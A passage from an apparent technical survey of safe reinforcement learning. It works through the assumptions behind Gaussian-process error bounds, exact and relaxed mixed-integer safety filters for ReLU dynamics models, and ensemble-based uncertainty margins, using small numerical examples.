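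Measurements can show that an assumed norm bound is too small, but no finite set can show that it is large enough, because the residual could have a narrow spike between two measurements. In the car example, if we ignore sensor error, any function that equals −2 metres at a gap of 30 metres has a norm of at least 1. If the next measurement, at 20 metres, were +15 metres, the norm would have to be at least 7.8.

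Some newer algorithms estimate the norm anyway. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from data gathered during optimisation and assumes only that the function lies in the kernel's space. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately over-estimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. Earlier work had proved only that the estimate was probably high enough. These methods don't require a norm from the engineer, who has no way to supply one, but their guarantees still depend on some assumption that rules out the spike.

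### The wrong kernel, the wrong noise

The theorem also assumes that the function lies in the kernel's space, which excludes even some simple functions. On the slope, the car's residual is −2 metres at every gap. This constant function has no finite norm under the squared-exponential kernel, because functions in that kernel's space must fade to zero far away. They must also be so smooth that their values on a short interval determine them everywhere.

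An easy fix is to add a constant, such as 4, to the kernel, which brings the slope into the space with a norm of at most 1. But the engineer has to know that the fix is needed. The squared-exponential kernel's space contains no polynomial except zero, so it excludes the polynomial drift of Jagtap and colleagues' jet engine. They argue that the drift qualifies because it is continuous. Continuity guarantees only that the space contains close approximations to the drift on a bounded region, and their norms grow without limit as the approximation improves.

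The length scale matters for the same reason. The function space for a length scale of 5 metres contains every function in the space for 50 metres, plus others. An engineer who assumes that the residual varies slowly may therefore exclude the true residual, and then no value of η makes the bound valid. The theorem also assumes that the kernel is known beforehand, but learners usually fit the length scale to the same data they use for prediction, as Jagtap and colleagues did. Fiedler and colleagues leave such fitting out of their analysis and say theory on it is only slowly emerging.

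Third, the original bound assumes that noise averages to zero and never exceeds a known size. Jagtap and colleagues use the bound with Gaussian noise, which has no maximum. The later bounds allow this noise, and *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) extends the theory beyond Gaussian noise, but still assumes a known kernel and a known norm bound.

Errors that do not average to zero are a more practical worry for barrier conditions. Castañeda and colleagues compute the rate of change of h from two successive states. If the car brakes harder between those states, the computed rate differs from the true one in a consistent direction. Repeated measurements reduce σ but not this error, so the interval can narrow around a wrong value.

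### Safety without a norm

Another response is to assume again that the residual is a random draw from the GP. Fiedler and colleagues describe a method by Lederer and colleagues (2019) that covers a grid of states, then uses a probabilistic limit on the function's slope to cover the space between them. No one has to supply a norm, and no one could, because a random draw from a GP has an infinite norm with probability 1 for the usual kernels, as Srinivas and colleagues note. The two theories therefore make incompatible assumptions about the residual, and neither generalises the other.

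The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) says the random-draw approach has advantages for very smooth kernels, whose function spaces are small, but recommends a bound that treats the system as fixed when a guarantee has to hold for the system at hand. Fiedler and colleagues reject the random-draw approach for SafeOpt for a similar reason, because the machine is fixed and only the measurements are random.

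Their own proposal drops the GP from the safety check altogether. It needs a Lipschitz constant L, the most that the function can change per unit of distance, and a maximum measurement error E. Suppose that the car's residual can change by at most 0.1 metres per metre of gap and that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres. After measuring −2 metres at a gap of 30 metres, the car knows that the residual at 12 metres is at least

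−2 − 0.3 − 0.1 × 18 = −4.1 metres

and the speed limit there is 16.3 metres per second. If L and E are right, this holds with certainty. The GP can still suggest where to explore, and its multiplier no longer affects safety.

Researchers disagree about whether this solves the problem or replaces it with another. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can often derive L from physics or a good simulator, because it has a plain meaning. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* counters that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm. This seems right when only data are available, because samples can miss a narrow spike that would raise both values. L is easier to choose from prior knowledge, since a mechanic can judge whether 0.1 metres per metre is plausible for a slipstream but nobody can do the same for a norm of 5.

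### What zero violations can show

Researchers rely on experiments where the theory is too cautious or its assumptions are uncertain. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022) combines a proof of probabilistic forward invariance with simulations that had almost no violations. Many other papers report no violations in their experiments.

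If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the largest failure rate consistent with no failures in n runs, at 95 per cent confidence. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, that rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

Ten clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent (the approximation gives 30). The 100 safe cart runs of Zhou and colleagues are compatible with a rate as high as 3 per cent. Their quadrotor failed in 2 of 100 runs, which is compatible with a rate as high as about 6 per cent, so these figures do not establish that the cart was safer. Supporting a claim of 95 per cent safety takes 59 clean runs, and supporting a claim of one failure in a million takes about 3 million.

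The rule requires independent runs, and time steps within one run are not independent. Ten episodes of 1,000 steps with the same learned model share that model's errors, so they provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent trials. During training, the policy and the model change from one episode to the next, so early episodes without violations provide little evidence about the safety of a policy that later learns to drive in the slipstream.

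When Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt the true norm, none of the 10,000 runs failed. By the rule of three, the failure rate was below 0.03 per cent, far under the permitted 1 per cent, so the bound was cautious in this test. But all 10,000 runs used the same function, so they do not show how the failure rate varies between functions. In the group's earlier experiment, the failure rate with a fixed multiplier varied enormously from one function to another.

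A clean record is also not valid evidence of safety if the engineer raised the multiplier until the violations stopped. The final setting then needs to be tested on fresh runs, and the discarded settings have already caused violations. Those violations are harmless in a simulator, but Fiedler and colleagues stress that a hard safety requirement rules out such tuning on a real machine, because the requirement applies from the first trial.

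## How can an action be checked exactly against a neural network model?

Neural networks can learn dynamics from far more data than a Gaussian process can handle. Checking one proposed action is easy, because the filter only has to feed the state and action into the network and compute h at the predicted next state. If the action fails, the filter must then find the nearest action that passes or show that none exists, which is harder. Trying a finite number of actions cannot show that none exists.

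### Permitted actions with a gap in the middle

Control-affine dynamics confine the permitted actions to one side of a flat boundary, but the permitted set can be non-convex when a network takes the state and action together as input. Suppose a car is heading straight for an obstacle, u is its steering command between −1 and 1, and the network predicts that the next h will be |u| − 0.3. The permitted actions, those with h ≥ 0, run from −1 to −0.3 for passing on one side and from 0.3 to 1 for passing on the other. This set is non-convex because the midpoint between two permitted actions can be 0, which steers the car into the obstacle. A quadratic program, whose feasible set is convex, would have to exclude one of the two ranges or allow actions that cause a crash.

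This network can be built with two units, because |u| = max(u, 0) + max(−u, 0). The function max(·, 0) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. As the action changes, the network's output follows a straight line until a unit switches on or off, which changes the slope.

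An engineer can avoid the problem by using a network that takes only the state as input and outputs f(x) and g(x), or corrections to them as in the work of Taylor and colleagues. The action then still enters the model linearly, so the ordinary filter works. Such a model fits poorly when the effect of an action levels off, as it does when a car steers so hard that its tyres lose grip.

### One neuron as four inequalities

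Wei and Liu keep the general network and formulate the problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their method, MIND-SIS, uses an encoding from a tool that measures how much disturbance to its input a network can tolerate.

A network with a single unit shows how the encoding works. Suppose a system is at x = 0.9 and must stay at or below 1. The network predicts the rate at which x changes, and a time step lasts 0.1 seconds. For an action u between −1 and 1,

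ẑ = 2u − 0.5

z = max(ẑ, 0)

x⁺ = 0.9 + 0.1z

where x⁺ is the predicted next state. From the range of u, interval arithmetic gives a range for ẑ of −2.5 to 1.5. The encoding adds a binary variable δ, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and replaces the maximum with four linear inequalities:

z ≥ ẑ

z ≥ 0

z ≤ ẑ + 2.5(1 − δ)

z ≤ 1.5δ

If δ is 1, the first and third inequalities force z to equal ẑ. If δ is 0, the second and fourth force z to be 0. The constants 2.5 and 1.5 come from the range of ẑ and are just large enough to switch off the inequality that does not apply.

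The limit x⁺ ≤ 1 requires z ≤ 1. When the unit is off, u is at most 0.25 and x⁺ is 0.9, so all these actions pass. When the unit is on, the limit requires 2u − 0.5 ≤ 1, so u can be at most 0.75. The filter may therefore choose any action with u ≤ 0.75, and this bound is exact for the network.

A network with 100 units has 100 binary variables and up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, on/off patterns. Solvers avoid checking them all by using branch and bound. They first let each δ take fractional values, which gives an easy problem with an optimistic answer. Then they fix the binaries one at a time and drop a branch as soon as its optimistic answer is worse than that of an action they have already found. In the worst case, the solving time still grows exponentially with the number of binaries.

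Interval bounds reduce that number, because a unit that is always off or always on doesn't need a binary variable. If u could only range from −1 to 0.2, ẑ would be at most −0.1, so the unit would always be off and the program could replace z with 0. If u were always at least 0.3, the unit would always be on and z would equal ẑ.

However, interval arithmetic ignores how units depend on each other. In the steering network, each of the two units ranges from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 for their sum, |u|, which never exceeds 1. This slack builds up from layer to layer and leaves more units undecided. In *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (Hu, Lan and Liu, 2024), computing tighter bounds cut the time for one MIND-SIS step from 0.51 to 0.34 seconds in tests.

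### How fast is the exact solution?

MIND-SIS is a tracking controller. At each step it looks for the action that brings the system closest to a reference state x_ref:

minimise ‖xₜ₊₁ − x_ref‖ over u, subject to the encoded network, the limits on u, and φ(xₜ₊₁) ≤ max{0, φ(xₜ) − γΔt}

The safety index φ is usually nonlinear, so it cannot be written as a linear constraint. Wei and Liu therefore replace φ with its tangent at the current state, which makes the check exact for the network but approximate for the index. They bound the tangent's error by 2k_φM_fΔt, where k_φ is the most that φ can change per unit of distance, M_f is the highest speed at which the state can move, and Δt is the time step. Adding this amount to φ as a margin preserves the guarantee, but the bound is crude because it is twice the most that φ could change in one step. Hu and colleagues derive a bound that depends on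 the curvature of φ and the square of the time step, so cutting the time step to a tenth reduces their bound a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for Wei and Liu's.

Wei and Liu trained three networks on data from a unicycle model, a simple description of a wheeled vehicle with four state variables and two actions. They compared MIND-SIS with shooting, which tries random actions and keeps the best, and with Ipopt, a general-purpose solver that improves an initial guess by following derivatives. This comparison included no safety constraint.

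| Method | Mean tracking error | Time, 3 layers of 50 units (s) | Time, 3 layers of 100 units (s) | Time, 4 layers of 50 units (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND-SIS | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.364 | 0.838 | 1.235 |
| Shooting, 1,000 samples | 0.13 | 0.021 | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| Shooting, 100,000 samples | 0.012 | 2.084 | 10.063 | 2.822 |
| Ipopt | 1.9 | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.033 |

Wei and Liu generated the reference paths by feeding random actions into the same networks, so some action always reached each reference state, which made an error of practically zero possible. Ipopt was fast because it soon got stuck in a poor local solution. The shooting method's error fell only about threefold for every tenfold increase in samples. Shooting is better for a safety filter than these errors suggest, because any sampled action that passes the test satisfies the network's constraint. However, that action may be farther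 from the proposed action than necessary, and a permitted action may exist even if no sample passes.

Depth slows the exact method more than size does. The three networks have 100, 200 and 150 ReLUs, since the last layer contains none, and the one with 150 took longest. In a separate scaling test, Wei and Liu stopped any computation that exceeded 2 seconds. Networks with two layers of 500 units, three layers of 200 and four layers of 100 all exceeded that limit.

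A robot that acts 50 times per second has 0.02 seconds for each decision. Checking an action against even the smallest network in the scaling test, with two layers of 50 units, took 0.033 seconds, and that network's prediction error was about twice that of the most accurate ones. Shrinking the network to speed up the check therefore makes the model less accurate. The network's shape also matters, since three layers of 50 units predicted better than two layers of 300 and took the solver half as long.

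### Searching for a safety index that fits the network

An exact solver still fails if the system enters a state where no action passes the check. When the dynamics model is an equation, an engineer can work out which states these are, as with the car's braking distance. A trained network has no such formula, so the second half of MIND-SIS searches for a suitable safety index by computer.

For collision avoidance, Wei and Liu start from φ₀ = d_min − d, where d is the distance to the obstacle, and search among indices of the form

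φ = d_min^α₁ − d^α₁ − α₂ḋ + β

The term with ḋ, the rate at which the distance changes, makes φ higher when the vehicle is approaching the obstacle. An evolutionary algorithm generates many candidate values for α₁, α₂ and β. For each candidate, the program samples states around the obstacle (40,000 in this experiment) and counts those where no action passes. The algorithm then generates new candidates near the best ones. The search ended with an index for which every sampled state had a permitted action.

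Wei and Liu also prove that if the samples are dense enough and the condition holds at each of them with some margin, it holds at every state in between. They acknowledge that sampling this densely is difficult because the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With four variables, 40,000 samples amount to about 14 values per variable. The same spacing for a drone with 12 variables would take 6 × 10¹³ samples.

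They then ran 100 random tasks that involved avoiding an obstacle and 100 that involved following a target within a set range of distances. The table compares the original index φ₀, an index an engineer had tuned by hand without considering action limits, and the index from the search.

| Task and index | Success | Safety violation | No permitted action at some state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance, original | 0% | 100% | 100% |
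| Avoidance, hand-tuned | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| Avoidance, searched | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Following, original | 43% | 56% | 57% |
| Following, hand-tuned | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Following, searched | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The original index failed every avoidance task partly because of the starting states Wei and Liu chose. When no action satisfied the constraint, the program relaxed it, so the hand-tuned index could run out of permitted actions without causing a violation.

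In all these tests, the simulated vehicle moved exactly as the network predicted, because Wei and Liu wanted to keep model mismatch out of the experiment. The zero violations are evidence that the encoding, the solver and the index work together, but they don't measure how often a real vehicle would crash. Wei and Liu acknowledge that the actions may be unsafe if the network does not match the true dynamics. Running the controller on the unicycle equations that produced the training data would have been a first test of that.

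Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the searched index is specific to one network, so retraining the network requires a new search. Hu and colleagues report that the search took 4.57 hours. At that rate, an agent that retrains its network after each of 100 episodes would need about 19 days of searching to keep the guarantee, which would still cover only the network and not the real system.

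### Allowing for errors in the network

Suppose the single unit's output, the rate of change of x, may be up to 0.3 too low. The next state can then be as high as 0.9 + 0.1(z + 0.3). The limit becomes z ≤ 0.7, which lowers the largest allowed u from 0.75 to 0.6. If the error of 0.3 applied to the next state rather than to the rate of change, x⁺ could reach 1.2 even with the unit off, and no action would pass.

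*System-level Safety Guard* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the mixed-integer program to errors like this one, as well as to inexact state measurements and motors that do not carry out commands exactly. The input to the network is then a range instead of a number, and the program must track that range through every layer. A unit can now be on for the whole range, off for the whole range, or on for part of it, so each unit needs three binary variables, exactly one of which is 1. For example, if the motor may deviate by 0.05 from a command of 0.25, ẑ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the unit's output lies between 0 and 0.1.

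Together with the prediction error of 0.3, this motor error lowers the largest permitted command from 0.6 to 0.55. A sensor error of 0.01 in x lowers it further to 0.5.

Li and colleagues prove that if the program has a solution and all three errors stay within their bounds, the next state of the real system is safe. MIND-SIS makes no such claim about the real system. The guarantee covers one step at a time, and Li and colleagues note that the program may have no solution at the next step. The ranges also leave out dependencies between units, as in interval arithmetic, so the program can reject actions that are safe under every permitted error.

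Their experiments are small. In the first, a robot moved among obstacles, and its network was a hand-built copy of the equation x + u. In the second, a car drove through a maze using a trained network with only 12 hidden units. The robot and the car avoided all collisions when the true equations produced their motion. Each solution for the car took an average of 0.14 seconds on a laptop, longer than the simulation's time step of 0.1 seconds.

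Li and colleagues bounded the prediction error by the largest error on the network's training data, which they had sampled densely from all combinations of states and actions. An RL agent that must stay safe while learning cannot collect such data, a limitation that also applies to Jagtap and colleagues' jet engine example. The bound is also the same in every state, whereas the disagreement among several networks could in principle provide a bound that varies by state.

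### When the shape of the uncertainty matters

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Persistently Feasible Robust Safe Control by Safety Index Synthesis*, assume control-affine dynamics in which f and g can be anything within a bounded set that depends on the state. The filter must find an action that satisfies the safety condition for every model in the set, which amounts to infinitely many constraints. Their solver starts with a few of the models and finds the best action for those. It then finds the model whose constraint this action violates most, adds that model to the list and repeats. For convex sets, the procedure converges to the exact answer.

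Three filters were tested on a simulated robot arm whose second link had an uncertain mass, between 0.1 and 1.9. The first fitted a Gaussian to the possible models with 95 per cent confidence, and it violated the safety limit in one test. The true distribution was not Gaussian after passing through the arm's equations, and even the 99.7 per cent region failed to cover it. The second used a polytope, a flat-sided region around 50 sampled models, and kept the arm safe. The third added the same constant margin in every state, which was safe but more restrictive. In a separate test with a Segway, it stopped the machine from moving at all.

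Wei and colleagues also tried masses outside the range that the filter allowed for. They used the continuous-time version of the e/η argument to bound how far φ can then rise above zero. The bound held every time but was often loose. With a mass of 2.0, just outside the range, φ reached 0.92 against a bound of 1.07, and with a mass of 3.0 it reached 1.51 against a bound of 8.75.

The method reportedly also suits neural network models, although it was tested on equations with uncertain parameters. It applies directly to a network that outputs f(x) and g(x). For a general network, an engineer can treat the action, such as a steering angle, as part of the state and let the filter choose how fast it changes. This rate of change enters the model linearly, but it affects h only after a delay, which makes a valid h harder to find.

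### Giving up exactness for speed

Hu and colleagues' method, BOND (Bernstein over-approximated neural dynamics), removes the binary variables that make the exact method slow. It replaces the kink in each ReLU with a polynomial that is never below the ReLU, so the program has an upper and a lower bound on each unit's output instead of its exact value.

The simplest polynomial upper bound is a straight line joining the ReLU's values at the two ends of its input range. In the one-neuron example, the line runs from z = 0 at ẑ = −2.5 to z = 1.5 at ẑ = 1.5, which gives z ≤ 0.75(u + 1). Keeping this bound at or below 1 requires u ≤ 0.33. A polynomial of degree two gives z ≤ 0.375(u + 1)² and allows u ≤ 0.63. The exact limit was 0.75, so both bounds allow only actions that are safe under the network model, but they exclude some safe actions.

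The program must test the worst value within the bounds. If the solver can pick any value within them, it can pick one that the network would never produce. Suppose the task required x⁺ to be at least 0.99. At u = 0.2 the unit is off and x⁺ stays at 0.9, but the straight-line bound allows z = 0.9, which would meet the requirement. When Hu and colleagues combined the relaxed network with the safety index from MIND-SIS, a vehicle collided with an obstacle for this kind of reason. They then spent 19.4 hours of search finding a new index based on the worst predicted state, and with it the vehicle avoided the obstacle.

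The speedup is largest for deep networks. The table gives the average time per step for avoiding an obstacle and the distance between the next state the program predicted and the one the vehicle reached. For the exact method, that distance was about 10⁻⁹.

| Network | Exact method (s) | Straight line (s) | Degree two (s) | Error, straight line | Error, degree two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 100 units | 0.058 | 0.0085 | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.026 |
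| 3 layers of 100 units | 0.338 | 0.022 | 0.577 | 0.034 | 0.019 |
| 4 layers of 100 units | 226 | 0.211 | 2.05 | 0.040 | 0.027 |

For the deepest network, the straight-line version was about 1,000 times faster than the exact method. The degree-two version was more accurate than the straight-line version, but on the middle network it was slower than solving the problem exactly. Hu and colleagues approximate one of the bounds by sampling and tune the allowance for the curvature of φ as a parameter, so the proof does not fully cover the program they ran. Like Wei and Liu, they leave the mismatch between the network and the real system for later work.

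Another way to avoid the binaries is to split the range of actions. For u between −1 and 0.5, interval arithmetic gives ẑ ≤ 0.5 and x⁺ ≤ 0.95, so this whole range passes at once. For u between 0.5 and 1, the unit is always on, so the condition is linear. *BaB-ND* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of splitting on graphics processors to plan how a robot should push objects or route a rope, with networks too large for mixed-integer programming. The goal is a good plan rather than a proof, so the bounds only guide the search. A safety filter would need bounds that are certain to hold.

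All the checking can also be done before the system runs, so that no solver has to run between actions. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train a policy and verify that it keeps a ReLU model safe for a fixed number of steps from every state in a starting region. They begin with one step and lengthen the horizon as training proceeds, because the bounds loosen with every step. The proof covers only the verified steps and assumes that the network is the true system. Retraining the model or the policy would require a new proof.

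### Filtering the action of a learned policy

Most of these methods follow a reference path. To filter a policy's action instead, an engineer can keep the network encoding and the barrier condition but minimize the squared distance ‖u − u_RL‖² from the proposed action, as an ordinary safety filter does. Wei and colleagues already use this objective. With binary variables, the problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program, which the same commercial solvers can handle. In the one-neuron example, the filter changes a proposal of 0.9 to 0.75, or to 0.6 if the network's output may be 0.3 too low. It leaves a proposal of −0.8 unchanged. A tracking controller would treat −0.8 and 0.2 as equivalent, since both lead to x⁺ = 0.9, but the policy may favor one of them because it uses less energy.

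A filter can also save time by running the network once on the proposed action and calling the solver only if that action fails the check. This lowers the average time but not the longest time. Failures are most likely near the edge of the safe set, where a late answer is most dangerous.

When the set of allowed actions is non-convex, a small change in the proposed action can cause a large change in the filtered action, which makes learning harder. In the steering example, a proposal of 0.01 becomes 0.3 and a proposal of −0.01 becomes −0.3. A little exploration noise can therefore switch the steering from one side to the other, possibly at every step until the car is too close to the obstacle to pass it. An algorithm that sends gradients through the filter, as Emam and colleagues do, does not account for this jump, because the derivative describes only small changes on one side of it.

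Wu and colleagues cite an earlier example of this kind of exact filtering, in which Kochdumper and others (2023) project an agent's actions onto a safe set by mixed-integer programming, using geometric enclosures of the states the system can reach. More recent filters for learned policies tend to approximate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* replaces the barrier condition with its tangent at the proposed action, which gives a correction in closed form. This works well if no network unit switches state between the proposed action and the corrected one.

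If a unit switches, the correction can fall short. Suppose the example network has a second unit, so that the rate of change is max(2u − 0.5, 0) + 3 max(u − 0.8, 0). At a proposal of 1 the rate is 2.1 and its slope is 5, so the tangent correction lowers u by 1.1/5, to 0.78. But the second unit switches off below 0.8, where the slope is only 2, so the rate falls only to 1.06 and x⁺ is 1.006, just over the limit.

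*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second policy to choose a flat boundary in the space of actions for each state, using an approximate learned model. The reward is higher for boundaries that restrict the first policy less. The permitted actions then form a half-space again, so the correction takes little computation. In the steering example, such a boundary can keep only one of the two ways around the obstacle, but as long as it keeps the same one from step to step, noise in the proposals can no longer switch the car between left and right.

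## Can ensembles and Bayesian neural networks supply the margin?

Li and colleagues used a single bound on a neural network's error for all states, whereas the margin from a Gaussian process (GP) widens away from the data. An ordinary neural network has no built-in measure of uncertainty, so researchers train several networks and compare their predictions, or put a probability distribution on the weights of one network.

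### Two rules for five networks

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task with different random choices. Each member starts from different initial weights and processes the data in a different order. Often each member also gets its own bootstrap sample, made by drawing N transitions with replacement from the N in the data set. Such a sample contains about 63 per cent of the distinct transitions. The members make similar predictions where data are plentiful, but their predictions tend to spread out where data are scarce because the random choices matter more there.

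Most ensembles in RL also estimate noise. For each state and action, a member outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimises the negative log-likelihood. For one state variable with measured value y, this is

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

The first term penalises a variance that is too small for the error, and the second penalises a large variance. Their expected sum is lowest when σ² equals the mean squared error. The total variance of the ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' σ², which estimates the noise, plus the variance of their means, or disagreement, which estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

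Suppose h is 0.08 and η is 0.2, so the next h must be at least 0.064. For a proposed action, five members predict a next h of 0.12, 0.10, 0.11, 0.13 and 0.09. A filter can use these numbers in two ways:

- It can require every member to pass. The lowest prediction is 0.09, so the action passes.
- It can subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. The mean is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.016, so with a multiplier of 2 the result is 0.078, and the action passes again.

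With five members and a multiplier of 2, the second rule is always at least as strict as the first, because no number in a set of five can lie more than 1.79 standard deviations below the set's mean. Adding members makes the first rule stricter, since the lowest of 50 predictions is usually lower than the lowest of five. It makes the second rule more reliable, because a standard deviation calculated from five Gaussian draws can easily be anywhere from 35 to 167 per cent of the true one.

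The rules also lead to different optimisation problems. If all members are control-affine, the first rule adds five linear constraints, so the filter remains a quadratic program. Under the second rule, the variance is quadratic in the action, so the filter becomes a cone program like the one for GPs with uncertain action effects.

Suppose that the true next h is 0.02, because the action leads to a state unlike any in the data. The action violates the condition, although it passed both rules. The true value lies 5.7 standard deviations below the mean, so no ordinary multiplier would have caught the error.

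### Learning the barrier together with the ensemble

Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, apply the first rule in a method called CRABS, which learns the dynamics, the policy and the barrier function together. The barrier function has the form

h(s) = 1 − softplus(f(s) − f(s₀)) − B(s)

where s is the state, s₀ the starting state and f a neural network. The function softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is always positive. An engineer writes B by hand so that it is close to 0 at safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones. At the start, h is about 1 − ln 2 = 0.31, and at every unsafe state it is negative, whatever f is. Training therefore has to secure only one more property: from any state with h ≥ 0, the policy's action must lead to h ≥ 0 according to all five members. This is the per-step test with η = 1, and it uses only the members' means.

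To enforce the property, the program keeps 10,000 candidate states and moves them towards states where the worst member predicts the lowest next h. It then adjusts h, and later the policy, to remove the failures it finds. An extra loss term penalizes shrinking the certified set between rounds. Unlike the exhaustive search of Jagtap and colleagues, this search can miss a state where the property fails.

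To explore, CRABS draws 100 noisy actions and executes one that passes the barrier check under all five ensemble members. If none passes, it executes the certified policy's action. The new data improve the ensemble, which usually lets the next round certify more states.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on two pendulum tasks and two cart-pole tasks, with two to four state variables. In three of the four, the best policy must operate near the safety limit. One rewards the pendulum for leaning at 0.41 radians, the largest angle at which it can still balance. CRABS had no violations in 16 training runs, four per task. The other algorithms had many, with at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on the simple pendulum. If the 16 CRABS runs are treated as independent trials of equal difficulty, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 17 per cent per run.

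CRABS needs a safe policy to start from. Luo and Ma obtained one by running the learning algorithm SAC for 100,000 steps, checking the policy every 10,000 steps and keeping the first safe one. SAC often violates the limits on these tasks, so the count of zero violations probably leaves out those that occurred before CRABS began. For the cart tasks, Luo and Ma also trained the first ensemble on 500 safe trajectories from noisy versions of the starting policy.

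The ensemble rule was not enough by itself. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned h with a hand-designed one, the method had many violations and earned little reward. They suggest that the certified policy sometimes could not find an action that stayed inside the hand-designed set. They claim no formal guarantee and describe their use of the five means as a coarse approximation of a confidence region. They also found that models with more state variables were harder to make accurate and calibrated, even on the training data.

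### From the ensemble to the real system

*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* relates an ensemble's error to the true barrier condition. Its method, PECTS, samples many sequences of actions, predicts their outcomes over 25 or 40 time steps, and executes the first action of the best sequence. It simulates each sequence with several copies of the robot, or particles. At every predicted step, each particle draws one member e at random and must satisfy

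h(μₑ) − κh(s) − L√(tr Σₑ) ≥ 0

Here μₑ and Σₑ are the member's mean and covariance for the next state, L is the Lipschitz constant of h, and κ is 1 − η, which is 0.95 in the experiments. The last term is needed because the condition concerns the average of h over the noise, which can be lower than h at μₑ by at most L√(tr Σₑ).

The margin L√(tr Σₑ) covers only the noise that one member predicts. The requirement that all particles pass accounts for disagreement between members, and is a randomised form of the every-member rule. With five members and 20 particles, the chance that no particle draws a given member at a given step is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent.

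Let ν be the amount by which the executed action passes the test. Suppose the member's mean is at most ε_μ from the true mean, and the true noise, measured as the square root of the trace, exceeds the predicted noise by at most ε_q. The proposition then states that

E[h(sₜ₊₁)] ≥ κh(sₜ) + ν − L(ε_μ + ε_q)

An error of ε_μ in the mean can lower h by at most Lε_μ, and the extra noise can lower the average of h by at most Lε_q. In the proof, these two bounds add up to L(ε_μ + ε_q), so the true condition holds on average whenever ν is at least that large.

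In the example with a threshold of 0.064, suppose an ensemble member predicts 0.11 with a noise of 0.02, and L is 1. Then ν = 0.11 − 0.064 − 0.02 = 0.026. If ε_μ is 0.015 and ε_q is 0.005, their sum is 0.02, which is less than ν, so the true condition holds. But if the true average is 0.02, the two errors must add up to at least 0.07, which is more than ν, so the proposition no longer guarantees the condition.

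PECTS provides no way to measure ε_μ and ε_q. Its training loss encourages a positive ν on recorded transitions, which leaves some margin for error, but nobody knows whether that margin is enough in a new state. The proposition also applies only to a fixed ensemble and a fixed h, so each retraining requires new error bounds.

Even with correct bounds, the guarantee covers only a short time. PECTS extends Cosner and colleagues' bound on the probability of leaving the safe set so that rare, large disturbances no longer dominate it. In one episode with a simulated car, the original bound stayed close to 1, while the new one was close to 0 for a horizon of 25 steps (half a second). For 40 and 50 steps, the new bound rose when the car came near an obstacle. These calculations used the true distribution of the disturbances, which a robot would not have.

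The experiments covered three simulated robots and two tasks: following a circle between walls and reaching a goal among obstacles. The table gives the percentage of episodes without a collision, measured over 200 episodes for each of five trained policies.

| Method | Unicycle, circle | Unicycle, goal | Car, circle | Car, goal | Double integrator, circle | Double integrator, goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
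| PECTS | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ensemble with safety classifier | 100 | 100 | 89.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO-Lag | 97.9 | 94.5 | 94.0 | 84.8 | 100 | 86.4 |
| CPO | 94.7 | 99.7 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 98.4 |
| CUP | 76.6 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 82.6 | 80.0 | 81.4 |

The last three are model-free algorithms that limit expected cost, and they trained for 5,000 episodes instead of 500. The closest comparison is the method in the second row, which plans with the same kind of ensemble but has no barrier condition. Instead, it subtracts 1,000 from the reward in states that a learned classifier labels unsafe. It was just as safe as PECTS on five of the six tasks, so most of the advantage over the model-free methods may come from planning with a model. It also earned a higher average reward on the unicycle's circle task, 1,275 against 1,195 for PECTS. All these figures are for trained policies,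 so they do not measure how often the robots collided while learning.

### A margin that ignores disagreement

Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, train an ensemble of control-affine networks on a million recorded transitions before RL begins. They chose offline training because earlier work had found that learning control-affine models online could be unstable. The prediction loss was comparable to that of an ensemble without the control-affine restriction. During RL, the filter requires

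h(s + f̄(s) + ḡ(s)a − pσ̄(s)) ≥ (1 − η)h(s)

where a is the action, p sets the confidence level, and f̄, ḡ and σ̄ are averages over the members. The term σ̄ is the average of the noise that the members predict. Narava and colleagues describe the ensemble as capturing total uncertainty, but the disagreement between the members' means appears nowhere in the filter.

Suppose each of the five ensemble members predicts a noise of 0.01 in h. With p = 2, the corresponding margin is 0.02, whether the members' means range from 0.09 to 0.13 or from −0.30 to 0.52. The margin is wider in an unfamiliar state only if the members happen to predict more noise there.

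The formula also subtracts the margin from the predicted state before evaluating h. This is cautious only if h increases with every state variable. If h is the speed limit minus the speed, for example, subtracting the margin from the predicted speed raises h and loosens the test. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by choosing the sign of each error according to its effect on h.

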